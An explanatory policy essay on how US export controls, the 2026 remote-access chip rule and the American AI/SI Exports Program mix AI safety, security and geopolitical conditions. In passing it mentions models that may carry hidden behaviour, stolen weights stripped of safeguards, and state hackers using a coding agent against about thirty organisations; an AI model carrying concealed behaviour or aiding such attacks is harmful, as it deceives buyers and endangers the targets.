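# Safety conditions and geopolitical alignment conditions in access to AI

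## Three kinds of condition on access to AI

Conditions on access to AI are the terms that governments and companies attach when they supply advanced chips, computing power or AI models. An access regime is a set of rules for who may obtain these things and on what terms. Some terms concern how an AI system behaves, while others concern who the buyer is, whose equipment the buyer uses and where the buyer stands between the United States and China.

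American export controls on AI began with chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tightly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, to ship them to restricted buyers. Remote computing matters because a company that cannot buy chips can rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the controls later extended to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in January 2025, under a rule that the government never enforced, and then in June 2026 to a running model that customers reach over the internet.

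Access regimes can also include financial and diplomatic help. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invites groups of companies to assemble packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers. Approved packages may get government advocacy abroad, faster handling of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, though officials guarantee none of these.

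The United States and China hold most of the power to set terms. Woodward and Rogoyski call them "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They say the two countries have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The United States still relies on other states to make its chip controls work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea among them. Companies also set terms, since a developer that serves its model over the internet can cut off a customer.

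Some arrangements are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one that began with an executive order in June 2026. The government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before they give it to other outside partners. The government selects these models for their cyber capabilities.

States can also set terms as a group by forming an AI club, which gives its members benefits, such as chips or models, and withholds them from states that do not accept its conditions. The 2025 proposal just mentioned would require participants to adopt an international agency's safeguards and keep track of their chips, and would deny the most advanced chips to other states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would make access to its markets depend on verifiable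 safety standards. Under this second proposal, a company from outside the coalition could work to meet the standards, but it could not change its home country's political system to match that of the states that write them.

### One data centre, three clauses

Suppose a nonaligned state, meaning one that avoids binding itself to either Washington or Beijing and wants to buy from both, orders a data centre full of American chips. The US government agrees on three conditions:

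- An evaluator must test any model for dangerous capabilities before it goes into service, for example whether it can write working attacks on unpatched software, and the model must stay under a set limit.
- The operator must guard the chips against diversion, which means the passing of controlled chips or computing power to a user who may not have them.
- The operator may use no Chinese supplier.

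A useful way to sort such clauses is by what would satisfy each one and whether a Chinese vendor could satisfy it by changing its conduct.

| Clause | What satisfies it | Could a Chinese vendor comply by changing its conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the model | A result under the limit | Yes |
| Guard the chips, written as a duty to lock, log and report | Every chip in its place, and records of who used it | Yes |
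| Guard the chips, written as a ban on companies with Chinese parents | A customer and ownership list without such companies | No |
| Use no Chinese supplier | A supplier list without such companies | No |

The testing clause is a safety condition, meaning a requirement about how an AI system behaves or is overseen that any vendor could in principle meet. A Chinese developer whose model failed could retrain it, add safeguards and try again. Government evaluators already test Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes measured Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, against leading American models on cyber tasks. The clause's test is also origin-neutral if every vendor faces the same measure and threshold. If only Chinese models had to take the test, or if they faced a lower limit, the clause would still concern behaviour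 but would no longer be neutral. A pass is evidence about the model, but much weaker evidence about the company that made it.

The ban on Chinese suppliers is a geopolitical alignment condition, meaning a requirement about a party's nationality, ownership, suppliers or foreign policy that good conduct alone cannot meet. ("Alignment" here does not refer to aligning an AI system with human values.) A Chinese company cannot become eligible by passing inspections. The clause might no longer apply if the company moved abroad or sold itself to foreign owners, but those would be changes to its location or ownership, not to how it treats its customers. The state that signs the clause can comply by choosing another supplier, perhaps at a higher price, so a requirement that excludes the company completely can be fairly easy for the state to meet.

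American rules often express this kind of condition through the term "country of concern", meaning a country named in US law whose companies a programme excludes. For the export packages, the International Trade Administration takes the definition from the 2026 defence authorisation act. It covers companies incorporated in or run from such a country, and companies under its majority ownership wherever they are based. In practice, China matters most. The full title of Simpson Thacher's law firm memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the programme as excluding Chinese companies and technologies.

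The guarding clause is a security condition, a requirement that protects chips, model weights or data from theft, diversion or hostile use. Researchers usually distinguish safety from security differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attack. By those definitions, some of what the testing clause covers, such as help with hacking, would probably count as security, because a malicious person has to ask for it. That distinction suits an engineer choosing defences, but this section sorts conditions by what a party must do to comply, because that is more useful to someone reading a contract.

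Lin and colleagues also point out that safety and security depend on each other. For example, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash. Likewise, if a thief copies the model's weights from the data centre and strips out its safeguards, the test result no longer applies to the stolen copy. A seller who cares only about safety therefore has good reason to ask for the guarding clause as well.

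### Why the guarding clause can go either way

The guarding clause can be a list of duties. The operator counts the chips, checks who its customers are, logs large computing jobs and lets inspectors in, all of which a Chinese-owned operator could do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes proposals to build part of this into the hardware, with tamper-resistant modules and chips that report their location.

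The other way is to specify who must not get computing power, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (19 November 2026) does. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". Exporters and data centres must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

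Country Group D:5 is the US export-control list of arms-embargoed countries, and it includes China. The State Department keeps its own list of embargoes to govern arms sales, and that list prevails wherever the two differ, according to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. A data-centre rule that relies on D:5 therefore applies a foreign-policy judgement about a country to every company based there, so a Chinese firm with a clean record needs the same licence as one that works for the army.

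Officials review applications under the rule case by case rather than refusing them all, so a company's record may still count. They also exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so the use of the computing power matters as well as the user's nationality.

The same rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau judged to present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting duties. Two data centres in Kuala Lumpur with identical physical security and record-keeping would therefore face different rules if one were American-owned and the other Malaysian-owned. There is a plausible security reason for this, since American investigators can reach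 an American parent more easily. But the Malaysian owner cannot remove the difference by running a better data centre. At most, the Malaysian government might persuade Washington to remove it by policing diversion well enough.

The November rule concerns "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that US agencies now use in place of "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in Executive Order 14434. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. For now, SI has the same legal definition that AI had, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. An SI semiconductor is therefore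 an ordinary AI chip, with no special connection to what researchers call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

The definition may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, rules that use the term could cover different products.

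### How the kinds blur

The November rule shows how one clause can serve two purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it on security grounds, citing weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The bureau also writes that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. An official who worried only about military use could have drafted this clause, and so could one who simply wanted Chinese AI companies to fall behind. The wording doesn't settle which purpose is at work, but the exemption for recommender systems is modest evidence for the security purpose, because a government trying to hold back Chinese technology companies in general would have little reason to spare their shopping and social media businesses.

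Bundling is a different and easier problem. In the call for export packages, a single subsection bars country-of-concern companies from supplying the data, cybersecurity and application parts of a package, and requires the lead company to describe its privacy and security measures. The two requirements are in separate sentences, so a reader can classify each one. An applicant must still satisfy both, so a group of companies with excellent cybersecurity is ineligible if it has one Chinese subcontractor.

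Some words cover both kinds of condition. "Trusted" is the most ambiguous. In the Congressional Research Service's account of early access to frontier models, "trusted partners" include companies that run critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, writes that approved export groups may supply "trusted international partners", where "trusted" could refer to a buyer's security practices, its alliances or both. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) refers to "secure, full-stack American" technologies. This pairing could lead readers to treat a system's origin as a sign of its security, or the reverse, although security is a property that engineers can check separately.

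"Safety" has the same problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the word has acquired many definitions that vary by community, and that this confusion weakens the engineering methods meant to keep critical systems dependable. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in American policy from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, towards AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack. That shift probably makes officials more likely to blur safety conditions with geopolitical ones, because a requirement to protect a system from attackers soon raises the question of who the attackers are, and officials often answer by naming a country.

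### When ownership is evidence

Some clauses about ownership serve a safety purpose, not just a political one, because testing a vendor's product cannot show what the vendor's government may later order the company to do. Even a well-intentioned company may have no lawful way to refuse such an order.

In the clearest recent case, the US Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that this was not a failure by Anthropic and that Anthropic could not have fixed it. They add that China has controls of its own and could restrict its companies' future models. On this evidence, a vendor's home country affects how reliable its products are, whether the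 vendor is Chinese or American.

They document the withdrawal of a service. Most bans on Chinese suppliers stem from a different fear, that Beijing could make a company spy on its customers or sabotage them. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off or watch the traffic passing through. The possibility of surveillance makes the fear reasonable, but it does not show how likely any given company is to receive such an order or obey it.

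A supplier's nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse its product. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. This gives possible targets a reason to take Chinese state hacking seriously, but a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have stopped the attack, because the tool was American.

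How much ownership should matter depends on the product. The vendor keeps control of a cloud service, so the vendor's government can intervene in it at any time. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines, and no government can switch off a copy already in the buyer's data centre. That copy may still have faults or hidden behaviour, but the buyer can at least try to test for these.

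The worry about compulsion can also be written as a condition that applies to vendors from any country. The state buying the data centre could ask every vendor whether its home government can order it to stop service or hand over customers' data, and whether the vendor would be free to warn the customer. After June 2026, an American vendor of frontier models would have to answer that its government can order it to stop service.

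## What the American full-stack export packages require

President Trump created the export package programme on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. A full-stack export package contains everything a customer needs to run AI: American hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The US government promotes these packages abroad. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a further aim, that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". When the Commerce Department set up the programme, it wrote no rules about how AI systems behave, though the phrase "governance models" might suggest such rules.

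The department asked for public advice in October 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), which drew 238 comments. Officials asked whether to create a "trusted partner" scheme for foreign countries and companies, when to admit another country's national champion, and how to reduce dependence on AI from countries of concern. None of their 28 questions was about dangerous capabilities, misuse or human oversight, but one could raise these subjects in response to a question about what extra conditions companies should meet in return for federal support.

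The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed something close to a safety condition in *America's AI Exports Program*. It recommended that officials favour packages containing "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software that buyers could use to test American models themselves. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would advise on the toolkits. The institute also expected them to help sales by giving buyers reason to trust American models over competitors'.

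### The clauses, sorted

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, issued its call for proposals in April 2026. It covers "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams of companies that offer a package before they have a particular buyer. Sorted by what would satisfy each clause, the main requirements are these:

| Clause | What satisfies it | Kind of condition |
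| --- | --- | --- |
| Five layers | A product or service for every layer | None of the three; it defines the product |
| Lead company | An American company with no foreign parent | Geopolitical alignment |
| Hardware content | Normally, at least 51 per cent American content by value | Geopolitical alignment, in a mild form |
| Data, cybersecurity and application suppliers | No consortium member from a country of concern | Geopolitical alignment |
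| Model ownership | At least 51 per cent American ownership and control, and no control from a country of concern | Geopolitical alignment |
| Open-weight models | No developer from a country of concern | Geopolitical alignment |
| Members, subcontractors and local partners | No company from a country of concern | Geopolitical alignment |
| Privacy and security measures | A description of the measures and the standards they meet | Security |
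| Export-control information | A list of sensitive items, destinations and users, and a description of the compliance programme | Security |

The five layers are:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, including cloud services
2. systems for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security measures for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses

A consortium must offer all five parts of the package, even if a customer later buys only some of them. The executive order's examples of applications included education, healthcare and agriculture. In the call, officials added finance, law, defence and government administration.

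Under the hardware clause, officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American parts, assembly and related services. They can still approve a package below that level or reject one above it. Taiwanese and Chinese parts both count as foreign, and a manufacturer from any country could raise the figure by building a factory in the United States. Officials took the definition of American content from the agency's existing rules on which companies may buy its export help. The clause is ordinary trade promotion, and it belongs under geopolitical alignment only because it concerns where suppliers make things.

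Applicants must also disclose any hardware-layer product from a country-of-concern company, though they don't necessarily have to remove it. Another clause bars such companies from being members or subcontractors, so the disclosure duty probably matters most for firms that only sell parts, such as makers of cooling equipment. Officials did not define when a seller of parts becomes a subcontractor.

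Consortium members in the data, cybersecurity and application layers face a flat prohibition instead. The security case for it is strong for some members, such as cybersecurity suppliers. They often keep privileged access to their customers' systems, so an order from Beijing to one of them could do real damage. A company that labelled a batch of medical images two years ago and handed them over could do much less harm. Officials apply the same prohibition to both kinds of company, regardless of what access each has.

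### Who may own the model

Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of any entity that holds the intellectual property in a package's model. This rule excludes companies from allied countries as well as from China, so a British or South Korean developer with a closed model would normally be ineligible, however good its safety record.

For open-weight models, officials allow an American company to satisfy the 51 per cent rule in the developer's place by handling the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. An American cloud provider could therefore build a package around a French open-weight model.

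Officials will not approve any consortium that includes an open-weight model from a developer in a country of concern, such as China, even if an American company retrains the model, tests it and runs it on American servers. The fear that Beijing will give a vendor orders justifies this exclusion less than any of the others, because a vendor doesn't control copies on other people's machines. Possible hidden behaviour in the model is a better reason for caution, but officials offer no test that would clear a Chinese model, and they don't ask whether French or American models contain it.

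The simpler explanation is commercial, since a government sales programme has little reason to promote a foreign rival's product. The executive order also openly aims to reduce dependence on Chinese AI. The wording leaves unclear whether an American company's heavily retrained version of a Chinese model still counts as "developed by" the Chinese company.

In exceptional cases, officials can also designate a foreign firm as a "National Champion Enterprise" and let it supply a package's models, the largest share of its hardware layer, or both. The Commerce Secretary must first find that the firm's participation advances the American national interest, so good conduct alone does not qualify a firm. The designation applies only to packages for the firm's home country. A designated French developer, for example, could supply the model for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Morocco.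 The exception relaxes the rules on hardware and model ownership but keeps the bar on country-of-concern companies.

### Local partners in the buyer's own economy

The broadest exclusion bars country-of-concern companies from a consortium, whether as members, subcontractors or "local implementation partners". Local implementation partners are companies in the buyer's country that install the system, connect it to existing software, train staff or maintain equipment. A company is barred even if just one citizen of a country of concern holds a majority stake in it. If a Chinese citizen owns 60 per cent of a systems company in Jakarta, that company cannot work on an American package for the Indonesian government, even if it has served Indonesian ministries for years.

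The rule therefore affects companies in the buyer's own country. The Indonesian government cannot make the company eligible by vouching for it or inspecting it. In countries where Chinese investors own many technology firms, the rule could noticeably narrow the choice of local contractors.

The security case for conditions on local implementation partners depends on the work they do. These partners include maintenance technicians, who have physical access to the chips and could remove them or copy data from the machines. They also include companies that teach schoolteachers to use an application, which normally can't do either.

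The ban is strict, but officials check compliance lightly when companies apply. Applicants don't have to name subcontractors or local partners outside the consortium unless officials need the names to calculate American hardware content. Officials appear to rely mainly on the consortium's own statement that it complies. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* list, as an example of a failed proposal, one whose consortium cannot "affirm" that it meets the ownership rules.

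The ban covers only the people who work on the package. The rules do not require the buying government to remove Chinese equipment from its telephone network, cancel a Chinese cloud contract or take a position on Taiwan. Under these rules alone, a nonaligned state could run an American package alongside a Chinese one, though a chip licence may come with further terms.

Officials expect a stronger case from proposals for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and where American engagement could influence the decision.

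### How officials choose

Meeting the eligibility rules gets a proposal as far as a "national interest determination". The Commerce Secretary makes it after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Officials use no fixed scoring formula, can change the weight of each consideration from one proposal to the next, and set no limit on how many packages they approve. They consider:

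- whether the proposal complies with the programme's rules
- how far it could advance the goals of Executive Order 14320
- its national security posture, including export controls, end uses, end users, cybersecurity and other measures to reduce risk
- its cybersecurity design and the standards it follows

For cybersecurity, officials name two publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk, and Special Publication 800-53B sets baseline security and privacy controls for information systems. Officials also accept comparable frameworks that suit the target market. This makes the security condition fairly flexible, and a company from any country could build a system that meets it. However, the ownership rules exclude Chinese companies before anyone examines their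 security.

These standards protect a system against attackers but do little to control what a model does for a legitimate customer. A model that helps a paying user write malware could run on servers that meet every control in the NIST baseline. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, but officials did not include it among the standards they named.

Neither the eligibility rules nor the selection considerations call for tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse or human oversight of the system. The nearest wording is "other risk-mitigation considerations", listed under national security. An official could use it to raise a model's behaviour, and a consortium could describe its safeguards voluntarily, but no rule requires applicants to address the subject. Besides the ownership example, the department's published reasons for refusing a proposal include criminal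 investigations into export-control violations and weak cybersecurity, but not unsafe models. Officials also did not adopt the Institute for Progress' testing toolkits as a requirement.

### "Secure", "trusted" and "vetted"

Officials state the programme's nationality rules openly, with percentages and definitions of ownership, so none is disguised as a safety test. The words officials use to sell the packages are more likely to mislead a buyer.

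The word "trusted" appears most often. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that opened the programme to applicants, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "trusted hardware", the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios of a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", and another Commerce official of "trusted partners". The programme's website, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, offers help with deals for "trusted foreign buyers". The word is applied to products, governments and customers, and each would need different evidence. In 2025, officials asked the public how they might certify a trusted partner, but the call for proposals contains neither a certification process nor a definition.

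*An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a blog post by consensusdrift, traces the programme's approach to American competition with China over 5G mobile networks. In that contest, the first Trump administration's Clean Network initiative promoted "trusted vendors" and mainly targeted Chinese suppliers. An official who learned the word "trusted" there may use it largely to describe a vendor's home country, while a hospital director in Nairobi may take it to mean that the system works safely.

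The word "vetted" is more likely to cause a practical mistake. The website describes the approved packages as a "menu of vetted" offerings, and officials do review them for ownership, American content, export-control compliance and cybersecurity plans. Approval doesn't require testing whether the models give dangerous medical advice, though a health ministry could reasonably assume that somebody had done so. The government may have tested some of the models under the separate early-access arrangement for frontier models, but approval doesn't depend on that either, and that arrangement is about cyber capabilities rather than medicine. The ministry would have to arrange its own tests.

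Professional readers can overestimate the controls too. In January 2026, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) wrote that the programme was designed to keep exported systems under "continuous, auditable control", but the rules published in April don't require any continuing audit of a system after its sale.

### From applications to approved packages

Commerce official David Fogel told a congressional hearing in July that the department had received 78 applications to the export programme, about three times its internal estimate, according to NewKerala's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He described the programme as a race with China that America "has to win".

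In November, the department approved a first group of 33 consortia. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that they have only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, because some companies lead several consortia. By then the government had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program. Approved consortia get government help finding customers, but no contract.

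The business software company Salesforce leads one of the consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud system, with data management from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other developers, and a platform for AI agents. A government that buys this package gets a service that the vendor can later withdraw or an American order can interrupt. The Institute for Progress had urged officials to favour American-run cloud services partly because the provider can check its customers and revoke access. It also listed long-term dependence on American infrastructure as an advantage.

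The department announced a second route for 30 November, for groups that form around a particular deal. These "on-demand" consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. A ministry that has its own applications but needs computing power could therefore buy just that layer with US government support, which removes one of the programme's more awkward demands on buyers. The April call left the detailed rules for such deals to later guidance.

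### Weak statecraft or ordinary salesmanship

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make the most detailed criticism of the April call in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that it is poor strategy. They object that officials never define the national interest, set out their four considerations in fewer than seventy words, and name no priority markets. Officials also don't ask whether a deal would go ahead without government help, so companies may use the programme to get support for sales they would have made anyway.

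Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that fixing this is hard. Deals that need government help are also the most likely to produce expensive projects that nobody uses, and the markets where American support could tip a decision away from China are the ones where governments most want to buy from both sides. They recommend concentrating on important clients in these "swing states". In rare cases, they add, the US government should initiate a deal itself and have American companies compete for it, so that the foreign government could choose among them and avoid dependence on one vendor. They would also make support conditional on customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling. The Institute for Progress had recommended the same three guardrails, but this is not independent agreement, because an Institute for Progress profile page lists its report under Winter-Levy's name.

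These critics want a more strategic programme and stronger security conditions, and they don't accuse officials of passing off a nationality rule as safety. But their complaint that the national interest is undefined matters for telling a safety condition from a nationality rule. If officials reject a package with moderate cybersecurity aimed at a market of little strategic value, an outsider can't tell which weakness led to the rejection. The department promises to notify applicants it doesn't select, but the call doesn't commit it to explaining how it weighed the considerations.

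Supporters can reply that the programme promotes exports and was never presented as safety regulation. The department describes it as an addition to its existing export services. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* defends AI exports as a source of jobs and growth and a way to counter Chinese influence, which is also how Fogel described the programme to Congress. On this view, it is unsurprising that the programme has no capability tests and includes no Chinese models, since nobody expects a country's export promotion to cover a competitor's products. Exclusion from a package is also much milder than a sales ban, because American companies can still sell abroad without the programme and officials can still help them.

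This defence is mostly right. It explains the requirement for an American lead company, the hardware percentage and the ownership rule for models. It explains the restriction on local partners less well, because replacing a Chinese-owned installer in Jakarta with an Indonesian-owned one adds no American jobs or content. That restriction serves the executive order's other aim of keeping Chinese companies out, and perhaps also helps keep the equipment secure.

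The defence is weakest on export licences. Licensing is a security decision rather than a sales service, yet a consortium that meets the programme's nationality rules can have its licence applications considered sooner once its package is approved. Officials still apply the ordinary licensing rules and may refuse.

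## Security conditions in chip licences and computing deals

The ordinary licensing rules changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to chips took effect. As an "interim final rule", it binds companies immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### Renting what a company cannot buy

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list that includes China. The requirement holds even when the buyer is elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy such chips but could rent time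 on them from a Malaysian data centre without one. The rental was allowed because the bureau had advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Congress had tried to close this gap. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Remote Access Security Act that passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House later passed a revised version, though industry groups resisted it and foreign governments were wary of such broad American power over a cross-border service. The November rule achieves much of the same aim without a new statute.

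Officials present the interim final rule on remote access to GPUs as "a logical extension of existing controls", but it leaves some doubt about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes officials' current position on those rentals as contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice may not be sure how officials will treat its old contracts.

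### When a data centre needs a licence

A company that ships chips to a data centre, or runs one, has to work through five questions:

1. Are the chips covered? The rule applies to advanced AI chips and servers anywhere in the world. A covered American chip still counts after somebody builds it into a foreign machine.
2. Who are the customers? A company counts if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, are in Macau or a D:5 country.
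3. How much computing power do those customers get? The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Data centres that share work as one system count together.
4. What do the customers use it for? Commercial recommender systems are exempt.
5. Does the company know all this? The requirement depends on "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

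If the answers point to a licence, the company applies and officials decide case by case.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

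Suppose a German company in Frankfurt rents 500 H100s to a Chinese carmaker. That is about 7.9 million units, so the German company needs no licence. If the carmaker wants another 400, the total rises to 14.2 million and the German company must get a licence first, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. It still needs the licence if it puts the extra chips in Munich but the two sites work as one. It also needs the licence if the carmaker's Irish subsidiary signs the contract, because the ultimate parent is in China.

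Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold has some basis in risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed at this kind of arithmetic. On 760 of those chips, the same run would take about five months. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can still do much useful work but would struggle to train a current frontier model. The threshold is blunt, though, because a supplier would also need a licence to rent 900 H100s to a Chinese drug company for modelling proteins.

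The customer checks, which foreign chip factories must also carry out, are broader than the licence requirement. They cover any ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, not only a headquarters or ultimate parent there. If a Chinese investor owns a tenth of a Dublin software company, the data centre has to find out about the investor, but that shareholding alone does not trigger a licence requirement. This is a reasonable way to catch shell companies, but it also makes customers with Chinese investors cost more to serve, and some operators will probably turn them away.

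Officials exempt recommender systems because they believe these "do not pose the same national security threat", but the exception may be hard to enforce. ByteDance, for example, both recommends videos and develops large AI models, and the two jobs can run on the same chips. A data centre that relies on the exception needs its own logs or a customer's promise to know which job is running.

### Five more countries

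The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will ever use the chips. The exemption for American-owned customers requires monthly reports to the government, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

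The listing affects companies that design chips as well as those that buy them. Under an older rule, a contract manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip until there is evidence otherwise. The November rule gives designers in the listed countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A start-up in Singapore could therefore find it harder than a French one to get the same design made in Taiwan.

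BIS (2026) said in its press release that the whole rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also restated its commitment to spreading American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The rule itself cites threats to American "national security and foreign policy interests", so officials do not claim that security is their only reason.

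### Does the rule track risk or allegiance?

Risk explains the choice of countries fairly well. Officials listed Singapore even though it belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. They would have left it out if they were only rewarding friendly countries.

One case behind the listing involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no chips in them. Malaysia's trade ministry has begun checking whether chips that entered the country later left it, and whether they did so lawfully. None of this proves that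 the chips reached China, but it gives licensing officials good reason to look harder at all three countries.

The Megaspeed case does not explain the rule's treatment of Thailand or Brazil. A Thai vice-minister said that the country did not want to become a hub for moving American goods to China and would watch data centres more closely, which suggests that the Thai government takes the problem seriously. For Brazil, the rule's summary gives only the general phrase "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and does not define normal risk.

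*S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter the country, because sellers record the sale there and ship the goods straight to their destination. This is normal for a trading hub and could explain the gap without large-scale smuggling. However, it makes diversion easier to hide, since the country on the invoice is often not the country where the chips end up.

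The list only partly matches ties to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Brazil and Indonesia are members and Malaysia and Thailand are partner countries, which could suggest a political motive. But the list also includes Singapore, which has no BRICS tie, and omits India, a founding member.

The exemption for American companies is harder to justify by risk alone, even though their parent companies are easier to investigate. The exemption has limits, since an American operator in Malaysia still needs a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But a Japanese or British operator there gets no exemption, even though its home government is a close ally with its own export controls, so the exemption depends on American ownership rather than alliance with the United States. Intentionally or not, it also gives American cloud companies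 a commercial advantage over every competitor in five growing markets.

The penalties come closest to a demand for allegiance. Officials say they will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". They may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export-control system, and may blacklist the people and companies involved. A government can avoid all this by policing diversion, so in one sense this is a condition about conduct, but the government would be policing an American restriction on China that it may never have adopted. Wong says Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get round them, and will help American officials carry out checks. The threat is mostly about risk if Washington accepts that as enough, but it is about allegiance if Washington punishes a country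 that investigates smuggling and refuses to copy the American restrictions. Import restrictions would also hurt exporters who have nothing to do with chips, so they would serve more to pressure a government than to prevent diversion.

Singapore's record supports a narrower remedy. Its police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed that June. Singapore eventually gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for knowingly supplying false information and barred her from returning. This could be read as proof that cooperation works, or that it was too slow and too mild. On 17 November 2026, the day after the bureau released the rule, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" by users in Singapore. These talks matter a good deal because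 the rule's summary gives no standard for leaving the list.

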